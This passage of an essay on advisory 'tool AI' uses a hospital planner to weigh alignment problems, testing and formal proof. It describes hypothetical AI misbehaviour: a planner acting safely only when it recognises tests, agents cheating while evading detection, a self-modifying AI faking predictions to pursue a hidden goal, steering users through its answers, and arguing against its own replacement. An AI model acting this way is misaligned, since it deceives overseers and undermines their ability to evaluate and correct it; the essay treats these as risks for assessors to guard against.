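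Karnofsky later joined Anthropic. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, he said that AI safety now offers many concrete projects with clear goals, after years when it mostly meant theorising or trying to persuade people to care. By that account, alignment work is still relevant, and much of it has become the kind he asked for in 2012.

### What the advisory design changes

The table sets out how much of each alignment problem goes away if a system only advises and does not modify itself.

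| Problem | Effect of the advisory design | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying the goal | Leaves it | The planner needs the same objective as an agent, though a person may notice a mistake in time |
| Over-optimisation | Leaves it | The search favours plans that exploit errors in the objective or the world model |
| Honest reporting | Leaves it and makes it more important | The manager depends on the report to judge the plan |
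| Influence through answers | Leaves it | Reports and forecasts change what people do |
| Stable self-modification | Removes it | People must still read and understand any new code before they install it |
| Resistance to correction | Reduces it | The planner cannot block a replacement, but its report could argue against one |
| Misuse | Leaves it | A capable planner also helps a user who wants to do harm |

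Yudkowsky estimated that giving up self-modification removes one dimension of the work. His estimate fits the table, but he was judging only the ban on self-modification, and it is the ban on action that makes correction easier.

The ban on self-modification has to cover the whole program. One commenter on *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* imagined an AI that can rewrite its prediction code but has an objective, U, that cannot be changed. The new code could find the plan that scores best on another objective, Q, and then return a false prediction in which that plan also scores best on U. The AI would then choose that plan, and so pursue Q even though U was unchanged.

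A planner can influence people through its answers in ways that a manager would not think of as manipulation. Gwern gives two examples for oracles, which might steer their users towards easy but useless questions, or favour changes that make the world simpler and so easier to predict. A planner rewarded for accuracy could, for example, encourage the hospital to fix every appointment months ahead, whether or not this helped patients.

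What the planner predicts is also ambiguous, as a commenter pointed out in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. The planner might predict what happens if people carry out a plan, or what happens if its own calculation outputs that plan. These can differ because staff may react to a proposal before anyone adopts it. A programmer who calls the planner a tool still has to choose which of the two it should predict.

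Even if a planner solved every problem in the table, alignment work on agents would still be needed, because other developers would keep building agents. Some commenters on Yudkowsky's reply thought this was the strongest argument against relying on tools. One commenter answered that people could use a safe tool to design a safer agent than they could build without it. That is a good reason to build the planner, but people would be using it to do alignment research, which would still be necessary.

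### What testing can establish

Suppose the hospital tries its planner on 300 requests and finds no harmful plan. If at least 1% of its plans were harmful, a clean record would have a chance of at most

0.99^300 ≈ 5%.

The hospital can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. To show in the same way that fewer than one plan in a million is harmful, it would need about three million clean tests. So testing suits a planner whose mistakes are small and frequent much better than one that might make a rare, disastrous mistake.

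The calculation also assumes that the planner behaves the same way in tests as in use. Suppose 5% of its plans are harmful in ordinary use, but it recognises 90% of tests and proposes nothing harmful in those. The rate of harmful plans in testing then falls to 0.5%, and the chance that 300 tests find none rises from about one in five million to 22%.

This can happen without any intention to deceive if a planner is trained on material that resembles the tests. Kutasov and colleagues found that training Claude on artificial temptations reduced its misbehaviour on similar tests but not on separate audits. The agents that cheated in 2026 while trying to avoid detection are a reason to take deliberate deception seriously too.

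An advisory planner is easier to test realistically than an agent. To test an agent safely, developers usually have to build a simulated environment, and the agent may notice that it is simulated. A hospital can send its planner real requests, withhold the replies from the manager, and have specialists examine them, so the planner has little to distinguish a test from ordinary use. However, the specialists can judge only what they can see in a plan, and nobody learns how the plan would have turned out unless the hospital adopts it.

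Testers can also examine the planner's parts separately. A commenter on *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* described how engineers might do this with an AI. They would define which inputs each part should accept and which outputs it may produce, then try to make it produce a forbidden output. After fixing the part, or narrowing the inputs it accepts, they would join it to a neighbouring part and test the pair, and so on. For Karnofsky's program, they could test the scoring rule on handwritten plans and the prediction function on staffing changes whose results the hospital already knows.

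The commenter admitted that the hard step is getting from safe parts to a safe whole. Another participant mentioned an attack on Google Chrome that chained 14 bugs together. A planner's search makes this problem worse, because the search will tend to find plans that both the prediction function and the scoring rule get wrong, even if each made very few errors on the testers' examples.

### What proof can establish

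A proof can cover every case at once. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, sets out a general scheme for such proofs with three parts: a mathematical model of the world that the AI affects, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the model. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on the approach through its Safeguarded AI programme.

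The scheme fits an advisory planner well, because the verifier can check each plan separately and does not have to prove anything about the neural network that suggested it. Suppose the hospital's model assumes that at most 12 patients arrive in any period of an hour, that 6 are already waiting at the start, and that the staff treat one patient every five minutes in order of arrival. There can then never be more than 6 + 12 = 18 patients in the department, so every patient has been treated within

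18 × 5 = 90 minutes.

This holds for every pattern of arrivals that the model allows. Testing could not establish this, because there are too many patterns to try.

The result is only as good as the model and the specification. If a coach crash brings in 20 patients at once, or a doctor falls ill, the assumptions are false and the proof no longer applies to waiting times. If the specification measures waiting time from registration, a plan can satisfy it while patients queue outside. Wei Dai feared these failures, and Karnofsky added others. The programmers might formalise their values correctly, but those values might lead to catastrophe in a way nobody foresaw. The AI's model of the world might also have a flaw that appears only after the AI has changed its surroundings.

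Yudkowsky accepted more of this than Karnofsky's criticism suggests. He argued that a self-modifying AI would certainly fail unless somebody had proved its goals stable, and might still fail even with such a proof. He thought safety depended mostly on proving the right thing, since most of the plausible goals that researchers could prove stable would still be fatal.

Staff could build a model of the hospital's arrivals and treatment times and check its assumptions by counting. Nobody has a model of the national economy accurate enough for a proof about a planner that advises on economic policy to mean much. A simpler claim about that planner may still be provable, such as that its software sends data only to the screen. The theorem about Scientist AI has a related problem, because its bound depends on quantities that nobody can yet calculate.

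Testing and proof work best together because a proof can cover combinations that testers would never reach, and measurements can show whether the proof's assumptions hold. If the hospital counts 15 arrivals in one hour, more than the proof allows, it knows that the 90-minute guarantee no longer holds.

### What an assessor should ask for

Someone who has to approve a planner should start with the plans it is allowed to propose and which of them people can undo. A program that moves existing staff between shifts needs much less evidence than one that advises on mergers or new medicines. For anything beyond the simplest planner, the assessor should ask for the following evidence:

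- The developers should supply the objective in a form that people can inspect, with examples of plans that it ranks differently from the nearest alternatives. If a language model does the scoring, they should show how it judged plans that other people wrote to fool it.
- They should compare predictions with results for the plans that the search selected. Accuracy on ordinary plans says little about this.
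- Independent specialists should list the important consequences of a sample of plans before they see the planner's reports, and then count what the reports leave out.
- The hospital should place some bad plans among the real ones, without warning the managers on duty, and record how many they catch. It should stop any that they approve before staff carry them out.
- The developers should disclose whether people's approval, or events after deployment, affected the training or the choice of version to release.
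- For any proof, they should state its assumptions in plain language and say who measures whether they still hold.
- They should identify everyone who can connect the planner to other software or install code that it has written.

Someone other than the designers should look for failures. When Yudkowsky explained to designers how their AI would go wrong, most replied that this was of course not what they had meant. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, he therefore preferred to explain the fault to a neutral judge. An assessor could do the same by paying outsiders to break the design and having someone else decide whether they succeeded.

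Some plans will lack this evidence. If nobody can try a plan on a small scale, undo it, or model its effects well enough for a proof, the assessor has only the planner's report and other people's opinions of it. A developer might still persuade the assessor to let the planner discuss such plans, but a hospital should not adopt one just because the planner has a good record with staff rotas.
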